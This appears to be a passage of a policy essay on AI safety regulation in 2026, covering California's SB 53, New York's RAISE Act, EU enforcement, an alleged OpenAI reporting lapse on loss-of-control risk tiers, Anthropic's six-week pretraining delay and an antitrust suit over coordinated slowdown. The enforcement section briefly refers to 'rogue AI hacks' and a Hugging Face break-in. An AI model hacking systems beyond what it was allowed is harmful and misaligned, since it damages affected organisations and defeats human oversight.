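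Legislators had considered writing the strong sense into law. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, would have prohibited a developer from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 contained a similar ban. Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", and in 2026 California's approach replaced it. California's legislators also weakened SB 53 before passing it. The California State Assembly says they removed provisions, including compulsory independent audits from 2030, "to address opposition concerns". They also raised the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million.

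According to the act's findings, the major developers had already made publishing a framework an industry best practice, and the problem was inconsistent reporting. The law therefore makes permanent something the leading companies were already doing. But those companies had built their frameworks around the promise to pause, which the states left out when they wrote the framework into law.

Europe came closer to the strong sense. A company that signs the code's safety chapter agrees to keep developing or selling a model only if it determines that the systemic risks are acceptable. The company sets its own criteria for "acceptable", but it has to justify them to a regulator that can restrict the model's sale. No American state has that power under these laws.

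*Trust but Verify* defends California's approach as a first step, arguing that officials don't yet know enough to write good detailed rules and that compulsory disclosure will give them the evidence to write better ones. This is sensible if there is time for a second step. The report's contributors also show how closely the field, the companies and the state are now connected. Since working on it, one author has joined Anthropic, an adviser has joined OpenAI, and another author has joined the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports. In Europe, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who disputed the origin of the term "frontier AI" in 2023, now chairs the scientific panel that advises on the AI Act, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

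The strong sense has since returned as a proposal. In his November 2026 essay, Amodei asked for mandatory outside testing, evaluators inside each company with roughly an employee's access, and government power to block a model's release or training. He also wanted states to remain free to go further than a federal law in most areas. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) strongly agrees about the states, though he finds Anthropic's overall standards "woefully inadequate".

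### Enforcement by late 2026

SB 53's first big test was the Hugging Face break-in, which the state said fell below the act's threshold for reporting (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Scott Wiener, the state senator behind both SB 1047 and SB 53, considers the narrower coverage of SB 53 a mistake. Even OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it after the hack (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The threshold may help explain why the first page of Bonta's complaint names the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance statute, both much older than SB 53.

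A simpler alleged violation emerged in September. OpenAI had said in its Frontier Governance Framework that it would give each new model a risk tier from one to three in each of four categories, including loss of control. The Midas Project found no such tiers in the reports on the next three releases, including GPT-6 Astra. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, quotes the group's founder, Tyler Johnston: "It’s totally up to them to choose what the rules are." OpenAI said it was confident that it complied and that its Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. According to The Midas Project, that framework has no assessment for loss of control.

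This is a good test of the third premise, because the alleged failure is easy to check and OpenAI wrote the rule itself. Before 2026, a critic who spotted such a failure could only complain. Now California's attorney general, but nobody else, can sue for a civil penalty under section 22757.15 of the state's Business and Professions Code.

In Europe, the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce the rules, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By November the Commission was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about their safety incidents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treats these incidents as the first real test of the European regime. A request for information is much less severe than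 a fine, but companies can no longer treat answering as optional.

### Six weeks of delay

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. (Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text and other data.) The piece was a sequel to his September essay calling for AI development to slow down. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the main passage. Amodei writes that Anthropic wanted a higher standard of alignment and security than it then had, and used the time mainly to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. He says that no incident prompted the decision.

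This is the best piece of evidence for the fourth premise. Anthropic imposed the six-week delay after spending the year removing commitments to pause from its policy. Amodei presents the delay as a choice rather than a requirement of the Responsible Scaling Policy. He calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimates in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that the six-week delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. This is mainly because Anthropic delayed one training run but continued its research, so it can keep finding better methods in the meantime. Lifland thinks the estimate slightly understates the delay's effect.

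The same group estimates that a less dramatic step in the essay could matter more. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to make later models more capable. If the company did this throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, the group estimates that full automation of that research would come about two weeks later, and AI able to do nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. Amodei recommends that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which the group estimates would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These estimates all come from one model of a process that nobody has observed, and Lifland stresses how uncertain they are.

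The estimate of two to three days fairly answers the claim that Anthropic gave the world six more weeks. It is less fair as a judgment of the delay itself, because Amodei's stated purpose was to improve security and alignment, which a company can do without postponing anything. The movement's two wings will therefore judge the delay differently, since people who mainly want safer systems got something they had asked for, while people who want restraint got only a few days. Lifland's group sides with those who want restraint on this question, because it would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China.

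Amodei claims more broadly that good conduct spreads through what he calls a "race to the top". When new recruits have chosen Anthropic for some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in it. Mowshowitz likes this but worries that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence, so its rivals have to join both races. The spread of safety frameworks after 2023 supports Amodei. Exceptions that apply when rivals are careless have spread too, which is further evidence that companies copy each other, though presumably not the kind of copying he intended.

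The movement's most ambitious request is for the leading companies to slow down together, and it has already led to a lawsuit against them. When Amodei published his first essay on 12 September 2026, Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all expressed agreement the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies. They argue that the companies agreed to improve their products more slowly than competition would otherwise make them, and that subscribers would get less for their money as a result (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The plaintiffs also point to a July statement in which senior staff at several labs described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow".

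Four executives publicly favour slowing down, but it is doubtful that this amounts to an agreement to do it, and a court may well say so. Amodei had foreseen the legal problem and asked the government to mediate talks among the companies, or at least enable them. The plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, doesn't dispute the danger, and says AI "could kill us all" if private deals among the companies control its safety. The plaintiffs don't object to any company slowing down by itself, but they say antitrust law forbids the companies to "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability". If they are right, each company may lawfully slow down only on its own unless the government steps in. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February because it thought it couldn't promise to slow down alone.
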